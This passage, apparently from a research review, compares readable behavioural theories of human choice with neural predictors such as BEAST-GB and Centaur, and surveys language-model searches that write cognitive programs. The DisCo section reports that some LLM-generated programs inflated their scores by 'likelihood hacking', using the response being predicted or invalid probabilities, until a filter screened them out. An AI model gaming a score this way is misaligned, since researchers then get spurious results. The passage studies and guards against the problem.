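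Suppose the choice is between a certain $10 and a 90 per cent chance of $11. The gamble's expected value is $9.90, ten cents less than the sure payment. But someone who imagines playing once will, nine times out of ten, imagine winning $11, and the extra dollar outweighs the ten-cent difference. BEAST therefore predicts that many people will gamble, because they would usually regret taking the sure payment. Someone who focuses on the worst case would take the $10.

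In the 2018 contest CPC18, researchers used data from 210 choice problems to predict people's choices on 60 new ones. Some problems gave people feedback on earlier choices, and some hid the probabilities. An early report on the contest, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), scored each entry by its equivalent number of observations. This is the number of people whose choices a researcher would have to average to predict the next person's choices as accurately as the model does.

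The winner, BEAST-GB, scored 23.7. It feeds the predictions of BEAST, along with 13 quantities based on the theory's parts, into a gradient boosting algorithm, which adds up many small decision trees that correct one another's errors. A variant of BEAST without any machine learning came second with 22.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20 with 15.2. With about 200 training problems, then, the readable theory predicted almost as well as the winner and much better than the entry without theory.

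The choice of theory affected prediction far more than adding machine learning did. In a follow-up analysis limited to problems with known probabilities and no feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 on its own and 16.8 as an input to a random forest. The best version of prospect theory scored 7.2 on its own and 7.6 in the forest. A researcher who took prospect theory as the best readable theory would have blamed readability for a loss in prediction that came mostly from the choice of theory. Plonsky and colleagues had expected these problems to put BEAST at a disadvantage, because its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback, while its rivals were fitted to problems of this kind.

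In the 2021 study, BEAST again led on small samples, but the unconstrained network overtook it as the sample grew. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the final paper on the contest, reports that on two large data sets BEAST-GB predicted better than dozens of behavioural models and better than neural networks trained on extensive data. Because BEAST-GB is not a fully readable theory either, comparisons with plain networks understate how much accuracy fully readable theories give up on large data sets.

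BEAST-GB is too complicated to follow by hand. But its predictions in the contest had a correlation of 0.963 with those of BEAST, so BEAST usually explains them fairly well. BEAST explains them least well where the two models disagree, which is where BEAST-GB's extra accuracy comes from.

### Choices that depend on another person

In a matrix game, two players choose at the same time, and each player's payoff depends on both choices. The table gives the payoffs for one such game, with yours first.

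| | Other player picks C | Other player picks D |
|---|---|---|
| You pick A | 20, 20 | 30, 10 |
| You pick B | 35, 15 | 10, 5 |

If you assume that the other player picks at random, A is worth 25 on average and B 22.5, so you would pick A. Game theorists call this level-1 reasoning. But the other player does better with C whatever you do, so a level-2 player expects C and picks B for 35. In this game, B and C also form the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by switching alone.

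For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions on 2,416 such games. No player faced the same game twice or received feedback between games, so the data show how people play a game for the first time. They measured completeness on a scale where random play scores 0 per cent and a neural network trained on the same data scores 100.

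| Theory | Completeness, per cent |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22 |
| Level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion | 82 |
| Level-2 reasoning, with networks setting two kinds of noise | 96 |
| The same, with a network also setting the mix of levels | 97 |

The noise comes from the same softmax rule that Program B used for the two buttons, here with a slope of $\eta$, so a larger $\eta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\eta$ at 0.2 and no risk aversion, a level-1 player in the example picks A with 62 per cent probability. The 82 per cent theory uses the same $\eta$ for every game, while the more complete theories use a neural network to set $\eta$ separately for each game, along with a second parameter for how noisy the player expects the opponent to be.

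The fully readable theory therefore misses 18 per cent of the improvement that the network achieves, and the hybrids recover most of it. To do so, they use an opaque component, as the mixture of theories for gambles does, although theirs is smaller. A reader knows what $\eta$ does and can look up its value for any game, but can't see why the network produces that value.

Zhu and colleagues made some progress towards replacing that component. They found features of the games that predicted the network's $\eta$ and combined them into an index of complexity, which anyone can calculate from the payoffs. The features include how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires and how hard it is to trade off one option's advantages against the other's. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure of their answers. The correlations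 were only 0.23 and 0.24, but they support the idea that people make more mistakes in complicated games. The standard theories had left out that idea, though it can be stated in a readable form.

### One network for 160 experiments

Centaur is a neural network meant to predict people's choices in many kinds of psychological experiment. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far.

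On people held out from training, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44. Fourteen established cognitive and statistical models, each applied to the experiments it suited, averaged 0.56. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had one of these models as a baseline. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, almost as accurate as the specialised models.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur outperformed the specialised cognitive models by 0.13 nats per choice, before rounding. This difference is modest for a single choice. Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the option the person picked, while the cognitive models assigned it 57 per cent. Over 100 choices the difference adds up to 13 nats, so Centaur assigned the whole sequence of choices about 440,000 times the probability that the cognitive models did.

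The way Binz and colleagues fitted the baselines probably exaggerates how much predictive accuracy readable theories lose. They gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for everybody, estimated from the people in the training data. Centaur also uses the same weights for everybody, but its input includes the person's earlier choices, so its predictions can adapt to someone who is unusually consistent or erratic.

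Suppose half of all people follow the win-stay rule 90 per cent of the time and the other half follow it 60 per cent. Using the best shared value, 75 per cent, gives a loss of 0.562 nats per choice, while using the correct value for each person gives 0.499. The difference of 0.063 is about half of Centaur's advantage, and it requires no better theory of how people choose. A probabilistic program could recover much of it by starting with a prior over the parameter and updating it after every choice, as the win-stay program with a free `p` does. The published comparison does not separate this kind of adaptation from better knowledge of human behaviour, so the 0.13 nats is best read as Centaur's advantage over cognitive models fitted in one particular way.

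### Prediction without explanation

Several groups of cognitive scientists accept that Centaur predicts well but object to calling it a step towards a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms, such as how memories form and fade, and that Centaur proposes none. They add that a real theory rules things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the true one if the training data contained it.

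This concern, which restrictiveness also measures, applies more to the kind of network than to the trained model. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a task that involved predicting other players' moves. Like the human participants, Centaur predicted people well (64 per cent correct) and artificial agents with matched statistics badly (35 per cent). The trained weights therefore favour some patterns over others, but nobody can tell which ones by inspecting the weights.

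Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data, though the extra training adjusted only 0.15 per cent as many, or about ten per choice. Their objection to the text format is harder to answer. People in the original experiments often saw pictures or had to respond quickly, while Centaur receives a transcript. No one had checked whether people behave the same way when given the transcripts.

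Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) later argued in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* that Centaur has really been tested on one task, not 160, because in every experiment it is given the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues. This argument seems too broad, since any predictor of behaviour could be described that way. But it explains why success across many experiments is weak evidence that Centaur works through them as people do.

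*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference with the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice and rewards change over time. Language models with no special training on the task, whose only aid was a description of its structure that they could look up, fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. If quite different systems fit human choices about equally well, fit alone can't show which of them, if any, works like a person.

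None of these objections makes Centaur less useful for measuring the predictive gap. A benchmark only has to show how much of people's behaviour is predictable, without explaining it. The objections matter to someone who wants to adopt the network as the theory once it has predicted behaviour best.

### Predictions for new people and new problems

A theory that predicts less accurately on familiar data may still be the better choice for a new setting. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this with the sums of money that people consider as good as a given lottery. They fitted models to the answers of some groups of participants and used them to predict the answers of others. They compared two economic models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two black boxes, a random forest and kernel regression (which predicts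 from similar past cases).

Within most groups, the black boxes predicted slightly better. To measure transfer across groups, Andrews and colleagues divided each transferred model's error by the lowest error any model reached when fitted directly to the new group. The middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest did much worse when it transferred badly.

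The groups differed in both their lotteries and their participants. When Andrews and colleagues kept only groups that had seen the same lotteries, the methods transferred about equally well. The black boxes' poor transfer was therefore due to new lotteries rather than new people. A random forest can't predict an amount larger than any in its training data, so one trained only on lotteries with small prizes will undervalue a lottery with a large prize. Prospect theory's formula still gives a sensible answer there if people treat large prizes roughly as it assumes.

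On laboratory problems from CPC18, BEAST had a typical error of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for a network trained only on data from online gambles. But the laboratory and online participants had behaved differently, and BEAST was designed for the laboratory. A network trained first on BEAST's predictions and then on laboratory data did better than either, with an error of 8.0 points. In the final paper on the contest, Plonsky and colleagues also report that BEAST-GB generalised well to experimental contexts it had not been trained on. It predicted choices there better than carrying over the choices people had made in another context.

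Centaur is the main counterexample. Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments that were not in its training data, and fitted each cognitive model to the most similar experiment in that data.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

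The scores are negative log-likelihoods. In the experiment with three options, guessing scores 1.10, so the cognitive model was nearly useless there. Its parameters came from a task with two options, and the formula evidently did not work for three. No cognitive model could be tested on logical reasoning, because none of the training experiments was similar enough to fit one.

Economic models transferred better than a random forest, and a fine-tuned language model, Llama, transferred better than specialised cognitive models. These findings are compatible because the random forest was trained only on lotteries, whereas Llama was trained on an enormous amount of text before it was fine-tuned on experiments. A readable formula helps in a new setting when its assumptions still hold there, and pretraining can supply similar background knowledge in a form that nobody can inspect.

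### Better theories that nobody has found

Every gap is measured against the best readable theory written so far, so part of it may be due to how people have searched for theories. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that a scientific community can keep the same working assumptions for decades even when other assumptions would predict better. Its example is risky choice, where variants of prospect theory dominated until an open contest in 2015 widened the range of ideas. BEAST predicts much better than prospect theory, which fits this account.

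A neural predictor can show where a theory fails. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. An explanation generated by a language model was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the best expert. The researchers wrote this as a formula and looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions beat it by the most. In all ten, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it.

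They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average. One part counts every positive rating as 1. The other counts them as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the best expert to the worst. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and the second and third experts both like product B. The strict rule always favours B, by two ratings to one. With a weight of $\sigma$ on the unequal counts, A's total exceeds B's by

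$$0.25\,\sigma - (1 - \sigma) = 1.25\,\sigma - 1$$

so someone with $\sigma$ above 0.8 will tend to pick A. Binz and colleagues compared the theories by the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty for parameters to the misfit, so lower is better. The strict rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the revised rule 71.7.

On this task, a rule that fits on one line closed the predictive gap. The result is less secure than one from a held-out test, because the researchers revised the rule after looking at the same choices they scored it on. They also fitted its parameters to each person separately, which was not done for the cognitive models in the main comparison with Centaur. The experiment was also simple, with eight ratings to consider and no learning.

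For harder tasks, a good readable theory may exist but be too hard to find. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, give the example of a buyer who accepts a car if it has at least a certain number of desired features. A readable theory is a list of the features that count, all with equal weight. Finding a list that fits the buyer's choices is NP-hard in general, so there is no known fast method that always works. If each feature can have any weight, a standard algorithm can quickly find weights that predict just as well. But those weights might be numbers like 0.37 or −1.2, which don't show which features are on the buyer's list.

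Searching through every possible list of features is harder for larger theories. With 10 features there are 1,024 possible lists, which a computer can try in an instant, but with 60 there are more than 10¹⁸. Most theories of choice between two gambles have only a handful of parts, so the hard step has been thinking of the right parts to try.

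## Machine-discovered programs as theories of human choice

Part of the predictive gap may exist only because nobody has written the right program yet. To find out how much, researchers have language models write and revise programs in the same format, then check how much of the gap remains.

### Learning from reward

Much of the evidence comes from bandit tasks, in which a person or an animal chooses repeatedly among a few options and learns from the rewards. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) applied the evolutionary loop to three such data sets, from 862 people choosing among four keys to earn points, 20 rats choosing between two ports, and 347 fruit flies choosing between two odours. For each species, their system, CogFunSearch, found programs that predicted choices better than the best published model.

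The discovered programs predicted choices almost as well as recurrent neural networks, which carry a list of numbers from one choice to the next as a memory. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), an early report on rats alone, found that a simple network predicted significantly better than the discovered programs. The search produced better programs when the prompt described the data and suggested a reinforcement-learning model, so it depended on published theory as well as on the data.

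CogFunSearch's successor, DataDIVER, removed most of the remaining difference. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, built it on AlphaEvolve and ran each search for 100,000 steps, at first without a penalty for complexity. They developed the programs on half of the subjects and scored them on the other half. The score, called normalised likelihood, is $e^{-\text{NLL}}$, where NLL is the negative log-likelihood per choice. It is the typical probability that a program assigned to the choice the subject made. A rise from 60 to 61 per cent lowers the NLL by about 0.017 nats per choice.

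The table shows how the best-fitting programs did on five data sets, in percentage points of normalised likelihood.

| Data | Lead over the best hand-written model | Lead over a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | 0.50 | No significant difference |
| Flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

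On the human data, the hand-written model was 6.7 points behind the network, and the discovered programs closed 5.8 points of that gap, or 87 per cent. A program could therefore express most of what the network had learned, so most of the gap on this task came from the limits of writing models by hand.

The last 0.9 points are harder to interpret. Kasenberg and colleagues fitted each program's parameters separately to each person, but trained a single network on many people's data because each person had completed too few sessions for a network of their own. With more data per person, the network might have led by more. On the monkey data, the network did worse than even the hand-written model, probably because the data set was small. The programs' lead there is therefore weak evidence about the format.

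### What simplifying a program costs

These best-fitting programs are Python code with sensible variable names and plenty of comments, but they are too long and repetitive to interpret. One of them tracks 20 variables and updates several of them in overlapping ways.

Kasenberg and colleagues measure complexity by Halstead effort, an estimate from software engineering of how hard a program is to understand. If a program has $\eta_1$ distinct operators and $\eta_2$ distinct operands (names and numbers), and uses them $N_1$ and $N_2$ times in total, its effort is

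$$E = \frac{\eta_1}{2} \cdot \frac{N_2}{\eta_2} \cdot (N_1 + N_2)\,\log_2(\eta_1 + \eta_2)$$

The learning rule `value = value + rate * (reward - value)` has four operators, not counting brackets, each used once, and three names used five times in total, so its effort is 84. The rule `value = reward` has an effort of 2.4. The measure does not depend on what the names mean, so replacing each name with a different single letter would not change it. On average, the best-fitting programs had about 13 times the effort of the hand-written models.

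DataDIVER's second stage simplifies the programs. Each run has a floor, a share of the best program's lead over the hand-written model, and the search looks for the simplest program that stays above it. Another language model then rewrites that program for readability, and software checks that the program's output hasn't changed. In the table, the effort figures are averages over all five data sets. For the simplified programs, the distance from the network is an estimate that assumes each program scores exactly at its floor on new people.

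| Program | Share of the lead kept, per cent | Effort, per cent of the best-fitting program | Points behind the network on the human task | Can a reader follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 100 | 100 | 0.9 | No |
| High floor | 90 | 30 | 1.5 | Often not fully |
| Medium floor | 75 | 14 | 2.4 | With moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50 | 10 | 3.8 | Easily |

How much the format reduces predictive ability therefore depends on what counts as readable. The loss on the human task is about one point if any Python program qualifies, but nearly four points, or more than half of the original gap, if a scientist has to be able to follow the whole program easily.

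But the low-floor programs were also simpler than the hand-written models, averaging 59 per cent of the hand-written models' effort. Of the 58 programs from both stages, 54 predicted significantly better than the hand-written model for the same data. Theorists had therefore missed programs that were simpler and more accurate than their own.

### A different account of how people learn

The programs for the human task contain an idea that the standard model lacks. In Program B, the theory of the two buttons, each reward moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the outcome. The version that Kasenberg and colleagues put together from the discovered programs replaces the value completely and makes the other options' values drift towards the recent average reward:

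```
value[chosen] = reward
for key in other_keys:
    value[key] = value[key] + drift * (recent_average - value[key])
```

In the program, a high reward encourages a person to press the same key again, but only once. The next reward from that key overwrites the key's value, while the earlier reward still raises the recent average, which makes the other keys more attractive. The program therefore predicts that a high reward from several choices ago will encourage switching. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data, where the latest reward made people more likely to repeat a choice and rewards from two to ten choices before made them less likely to repeat it.

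Some of the programs also treat habit in an unusual way, letting the tendency to repeat a key drop to zero as soon as the person presses a different one. In the data, the chance that people returned to a key after a single switch rose with the length of the earlier run up to about five presses, then fell for longer runs. The hand-written model predicts that this chance keeps rising.

These checks used the data set that had produced the programs, so a new experiment would be a stronger test. Reading the code wasn't enough to find the overwriting rule. At first the researchers thought the programs used ordinary gradual learning. They then used software to delete or replace the programs' operations one at a time and rescore the results, and found that overwriting would do just as well.

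### Choosing the simplest good program

When a search produces thousands of programs, researchers need a rule for choosing one to study. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives such a rule in a study of repeated rock-paper-scissors. In the human data, 411 people made 129,087 choices in 300-round games against computer opponents. Each of the 15 opponents followed a pattern that a player could exploit, such as copying the player's last move 90 per cent of the time. Four language models also played 90,000 rounds each.

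On the human data, the best program from AlphaEvolve predicted about as well as a recurrent network and significantly better than an extended version of a standard theory of how people learn in games. On the language-model data, the programs matched the network for GPT OSS 120B and beat it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

The networks were small, with 8 or 16 units per layer, and Wang and colleagues attribute their poorer results to overfitting. For every method, they reported the best of three runs as judged on the test data, which makes all the scores look slightly better than they should. The tie on human data shows that a program can match a network of this size, but a larger network with more data might still find further patterns.

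To choose a program, Wang and colleagues start from the accuracy-against-complexity frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. A program is on the frontier if no other program beats it on one measure without losing on the other. They then take the simplest program on the frontier whose normalised likelihood is within 0.005 of the best. Suppose a search has found four programs:

| Program | Normalised likelihood | Halstead effort |
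|---|---|---|
| P | 0.480 | 90,000 |
| Q | 0.477 | 25,000 |
| R | 0.476 | 40,000 |
| S | 0.470 | 6,000 |

R is not on the frontier, because Q is both more accurate and simpler. The cut-off of 0.475 excludes S, and Q is simpler than P, so the rule picks Q. In this example the rule could lose at most about 0.01 nats per choice, or 3 nats over a 300-round game. The tolerance of 0.005 is a matter of judgement, and with 0.011 the rule would have picked S.

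The program the rule picked for people has ten adjustable parameters. It keeps a running tally of the opponent's moves and a table of 27 values, which record how well each move has worked in different situations. It learns at different rates from results that are better and worse than expected, and has a parameter for repeating the last move. Its choices become more random after a surprising result. For the two Gemini models, the chosen programs instead track which move the opponent tends to play after each of its previous moves, and the program for GPT-5.1 looks back two moves. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why these models won more often than people did.

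They also refitted each program's parameters to the other players' choices. Even then, the human program predicted every language model worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did. So the human program isn't just a flexible formula that fits any player equally well.

### Faster searches and invalid programs

In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) used much less computation to search for theories. Their system, GeCCo, gives open language models with about 70 billion weights a description of a task, some participants' choices and a code template. In each of ten rounds, the language model writes three programs, and GeCCo fits them to other participants' choices and adds the best program so far to the next prompt. A full search takes at most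 eight hours on four graphics cards.

They tested it on published data from four kinds of experiment. The table gives average scores per person, and lower scores are better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) here is the version used earlier for causal graphs multiplied by minus two. The negative log-likelihoods are totals over all of a person's choices.

| Task | Best published model, BIC | GeCCo, BIC | Centaur, negative log-likelihood | GeCCo, negative log-likelihood |
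|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options with four features | 52.0 | 39.4 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Learning from the results of both options | 85.2 | 78.0 | 53.6 | 26.2 |
| Two-step planning | 437.4 | 432.5 | 206.0 | 214.1 |
| Learning under memory load | 275.2 | 267.3 | 127.4 | 120.7 |

GeCCo had the better average on every task, though its advantage on the planning task was not statistically significant. Its program for the first task is very short. Each feature has a validity, which is how reliably it identifies the better option. The program multiplies the first feature's validity by 1, the second's by a discount $d$, the third's by $d^2$ and the fourth's by $d^3$, and adds up each option's features using these products as weights.

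Suppose the validities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Option A has only the first feature, and option B has the other three. With $d = 1$, B wins by 2.1 to 0.9. With $d = 0.4$, A wins by 0.9 to 0.47, because the most reliable feature outweighs the rest combined. The published model could also represent both kinds of person, but it needed four fitted weights.

The scores against Centaur, the network trained on 160 experiments, can't show that the programs would predict a person's next choices better than Centaur, even though they look like the strongest evidence yet that readable programs lose no accuracy. Rmus and colleagues held out whole people, but they calculated the BIC scores on the same choices they had used to fit the programs. The negative log-likelihoods appear to come from the same fits, since doubling them and adding a plausible penalty for parameters roughly reproduces the BIC on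 three of the four tasks. Centaur's weights were fixed before it was tested on these choices, so the comparison probably favours the programs.

Short searches can also end with programs that only seem to predict. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, and only three of the five final programs for each task were valid. Some of the invalid programs used a person's response to predict that same response. Others miscalculated the likelihood, for example by using probabilities that didn't add up to one. These errors are forms of likelihood hacking, even if they were unintentional.

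Their own system, DisCo, has the language model write only the choice probabilities, and separate code that the model can't edit calculates the likelihood. Before scoring a program, a filter checks that

- the same inputs always give the same prediction
- the prediction doesn't use the choice it is meant to predict
- changing later data doesn't change earlier predictions
- the code doesn't count backwards from the end of a list, which could give the first prediction access to the last observation.

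A second component removes redundant parameters. Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on a planning task with 548 people, a learning task with 386 and a memory task with 1,358. DisCo found a valid program in every run, and on each task its programs had a better average BIC on held-out people than the standard models. On the planning task, the average was 221, compared with 255 for the better of the two standard models. The standard model for the learning task has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The discovered program has a single rate and lets the values of unchosen options fade, so under this program differences between people come from forgetting.

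Kwon and colleagues then switched off the filter on the planning task. In one comparison, which also left out the component that removes parameters, the average BIC improved from 218 to 158, but its standard deviation across runs rose from 3 to 66. Of the programs the search accepted, 17.8 per cent gave different predictions for the same inputs and 2.5 per cent used the choice they were supposed to predict, so the improvement was at least partly spurious. In another comparison, with a different starting program, removing the filter barely changed the score.

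The filter also made the fitted parameters more meaningful. In the runs that Kwon and colleagues highlight, valid programs included a weight for planning ahead, which was higher in people with higher IQ and lower in older people, as earlier studies had found. These correlations were weak, with magnitudes of around 0.2 or less. Some runs without the filter had a better BIC but did not show this pattern.

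DisCo's competitors were standard cognitive models and GeCCo, so its results don't measure how it compares with a neural predictor. However, they show that a search can appear to outperform any competitor if nothing checks the programs it produces.

### A system that runs its own experiments

All of these searches used existing data. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, which also designs experiments and recruits participants online. In its main task, people choose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts and how reliable each expert is.

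AutoCog always keeps two competing theories, each with an English description and a program. One cycle on simulated data started with take-the-best, in which people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other, and tallying, in which they count positive ratings.

1. A language model designed pairs of products on which the theories disagreed, such as one that only the best expert liked against one that several weaker experts liked. It also chose a measure, the share of choices on these pairs that matched take-the-best.
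2. The system collected choices from simulated participants, who secretly followed a third strategy that adds up the ratings weighted by each expert's reliability.
3. It simulated both theories on the same pairs and compared them with the choices. The observed share fell between the two predictions, so a language model concluded that participants were using both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability.
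4. Another language model wrote a weighted sum as a new theory, which replaced take-the-best.

The next cycle would look for pairs for which the weighted sum and tallying predict different choices. AutoCog gives each theory a range of parameter values instead of fitting parameters to the observed choices. It then simulates people with values drawn from that range and keeps theories that reproduce the results of all the experiments so far.

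In the first study with real participants, AutoCog started with take-the-best and the weighted sum, and ran ten experiments with a total of 250 people over five cycles. The mean squared error of its best theory fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the last, so the typical error in predicting the share of people who chose a product fell from about 30 percentage points to about 10. The ten experiments include the ones AutoCog used to revise its theories, so this is not a held-out score.

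The winning theory raises each expert's reliability to a power and uses the result as a weight. A power of 0 gives every expert the same weight, which is tallying. A power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and a large power lets the most reliable expert outweigh all the others, as in take-the-best.

Jagadish and colleagues then tested it on an older experiment that AutoCog had not used, with 24 pairs of products.

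| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCog's theory | 0.038 | 19 |
| Weighted sum | 0.054 | 23 |
| Take-the-best | 0.076 | 28 |
| Tallying | 0.078 | 28 |

The new theory did best, although its error was about twice as large as in AutoCog's own experiments. The models it was compared with were also fairly weak. Jagadish and colleagues did not include the original study's best model, which according to Rmus and colleagues was a weighted sum with weights fitted to each person's choices.

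The study compared AutoCog's theories only with such simple strategies, not with a neural predictor, so it does not measure the predictive gap. The final error suggests that the gap in AutoCog's own experiments may have been small. If 25 people each answer a question once and the true split is even, chance alone moves the observed share by about 10 points, which is as large as the theory's whole error.

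In a second study, the experts gave scores instead of a yes or no. AutoCog's two final theories were equally accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.018. In the first, each extra point adds less than the one before, while in the second, people treat any score above a threshold as good enough. Jagadish and colleagues preferred the first because it predicted a nearly even split for 20 per cent of the pairs, compared with 54 per cent for the second.

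They registered three predictions of the diminishing-returns theory in advance and tested them on new participants. On pairs designed to separate the theories, people's choices matched diminishing returns 26 to 36 percentage points more often than they matched the weighted sum, tallying or take-the-best. The second prediction was that an advantage at the low end of the scale would count for more than an equal one at the high end. For example, people should tend to prefer scores of 1 and 4 to scores of 0 and 5. Participants chose the low-end advantage 58 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 62).

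The third result was the weakest. If one expert scores two products 2 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 2, adding three points to every score leaves the differences unchanged, but under diminishing returns those differences should matter less. If scores count as their square roots, the gap between 2 and 0 is 1.41, while the gap between 5 and 3 is 0.50. The share of people who chose the predicted product fell from 77.4 to 74.5 per cent. This drop passed the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.036), but the 95 per cent interval for the difference included zero (−0.3 to 6.1 points).

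The study did not include pairs designed to separate diminishing returns from the threshold theory, which had fitted equally well. With a low threshold, that theory also predicts that people prefer 1 and 4 to 0 and 5. The new experiment therefore gives good evidence against the three older strategies, but weaker evidence for diminishing returns.

Language models may also be biased towards theories in their training data. To test this, Jagadish and colleagues simulated people who followed odd strategies, such as alternating between the two positions or trusting the least reliable expert. AutoCog recovered most of these strategies within five cycles, but took 20 to approximate two others: using a single expert and going against the majority.

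### Starting from the network

A neural predictor can also help researchers improve a readable theory. Suppose a person makes a choice that the theory gave a 10 per cent probability. The theory may be wrong, or the choice may have been unpredictable. If a good network gave it 12 per cent, the choice was probably unpredictable, but if the network gave it 80 per cent, the theory has missed a pattern. In scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed in 2020, researchers list the choices where the network most outperforms the theory, look for what those choices have in common, revise the theory and repeat the process.

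Binz and colleagues followed this procedure when they used Centaur to repair a rule about expert ratings. Like GeCCo's discounted weights and AutoCog's powers, their revised rule lets people differ in how much extra weight they give to the most reliable experts. Jagadish and colleagues see this agreement as independent rediscovery, and note that their language model's training data ended before the other two theories were published. But Rmus and colleagues point out that their program resembles a 2018 theory that places the classic strategies on a continuum. All three projects used language models that could have learned about the 2018 theory, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be.

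Scientific regret minimisation can only reveal patterns that the network has learned. On the monkey data, where the network predicted worse than the hand-written model, many of the apparent errors in the theory would have been errors in the network.

A third option is to make the network itself small enough to read. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with just one to four units often outperform classical cognitive models. A network with one unit stores a single number. In the two-button task, four curves fully describe how that number changes, one for each combination of button and outcome. Anyone could plot them or copy them into a short program. With four units, each update depends on four numbers at once, so no single graph can show it.

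The best network size depends on the data. Kasenberg and colleagues tried networks with between 1 and 128 units, and the best one had two units for the monkey data and 16 for the human data.

Disentangled recurrent networks can start with more units, but their training discourages them from using more than they need. It adds noise to the connections between the network's memory and its inputs, and penalizes each bit of information that gets through. A connection stays open only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Ideally, each number that remains in memory depends on only a few inputs, and a reader can plot how it changes. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces a related system that fits recurrent networks as a step towards short equations.

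These networks are easier to optimise than programs, but their variables have no names, so a researcher has to work out whether a number represents a value, a habit or something else. A program written by a language model has named variables, which help if the names are accurate. Familiar code can also mislead a reader, as the apparent learning rule in the human bandit programs shows.

### What these tasks have in common

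The discovered programs have succeeded on tasks that give a theory very little information to use. People chose between two, three or four options, or made two such choices in a row. The learning, planning and rock-paper-scissors tasks lasted between about 90 and 300 rounds. In the tasks with expert ratings, a theory could treat each choice separately.

Researchers also fixed the inputs in advance. A bandit program receives the last choice, the last reward and whatever it has stored in memory. A rock-paper-scissors program also receives the opponent's move, and a program in AutoCog's experiments receives the ratings and each expert's reliability. With so few inputs, a program of a page or less can cover everything that might matter, and a computer can score thousands of candidates.

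The recurrent networks received the same inputs as the programs, so the comparisons measure how well each predicts from that information. They can't show whether a program would predict as well as a network if the inputs included a conversation or a photograph, or if people could do something the experimenter hadn't listed as an option.

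## Open-ended human reasoning and behaviour

In the bandit tasks and repeated games, a few numbers gave a program all the relevant information, and people had at most four options. Outside the laboratory, people respond to sentences, pictures and years of experience, and often nobody has listed their possible actions. Readable theories have begun to cover such settings, mostly because language models can now turn open-ended material into variables and code. But few studies compare these theories with a neural predictor trained on data from the same people, so the predictive gap is much harder to measure here than for gambles.

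### Wrong answers to visual puzzles

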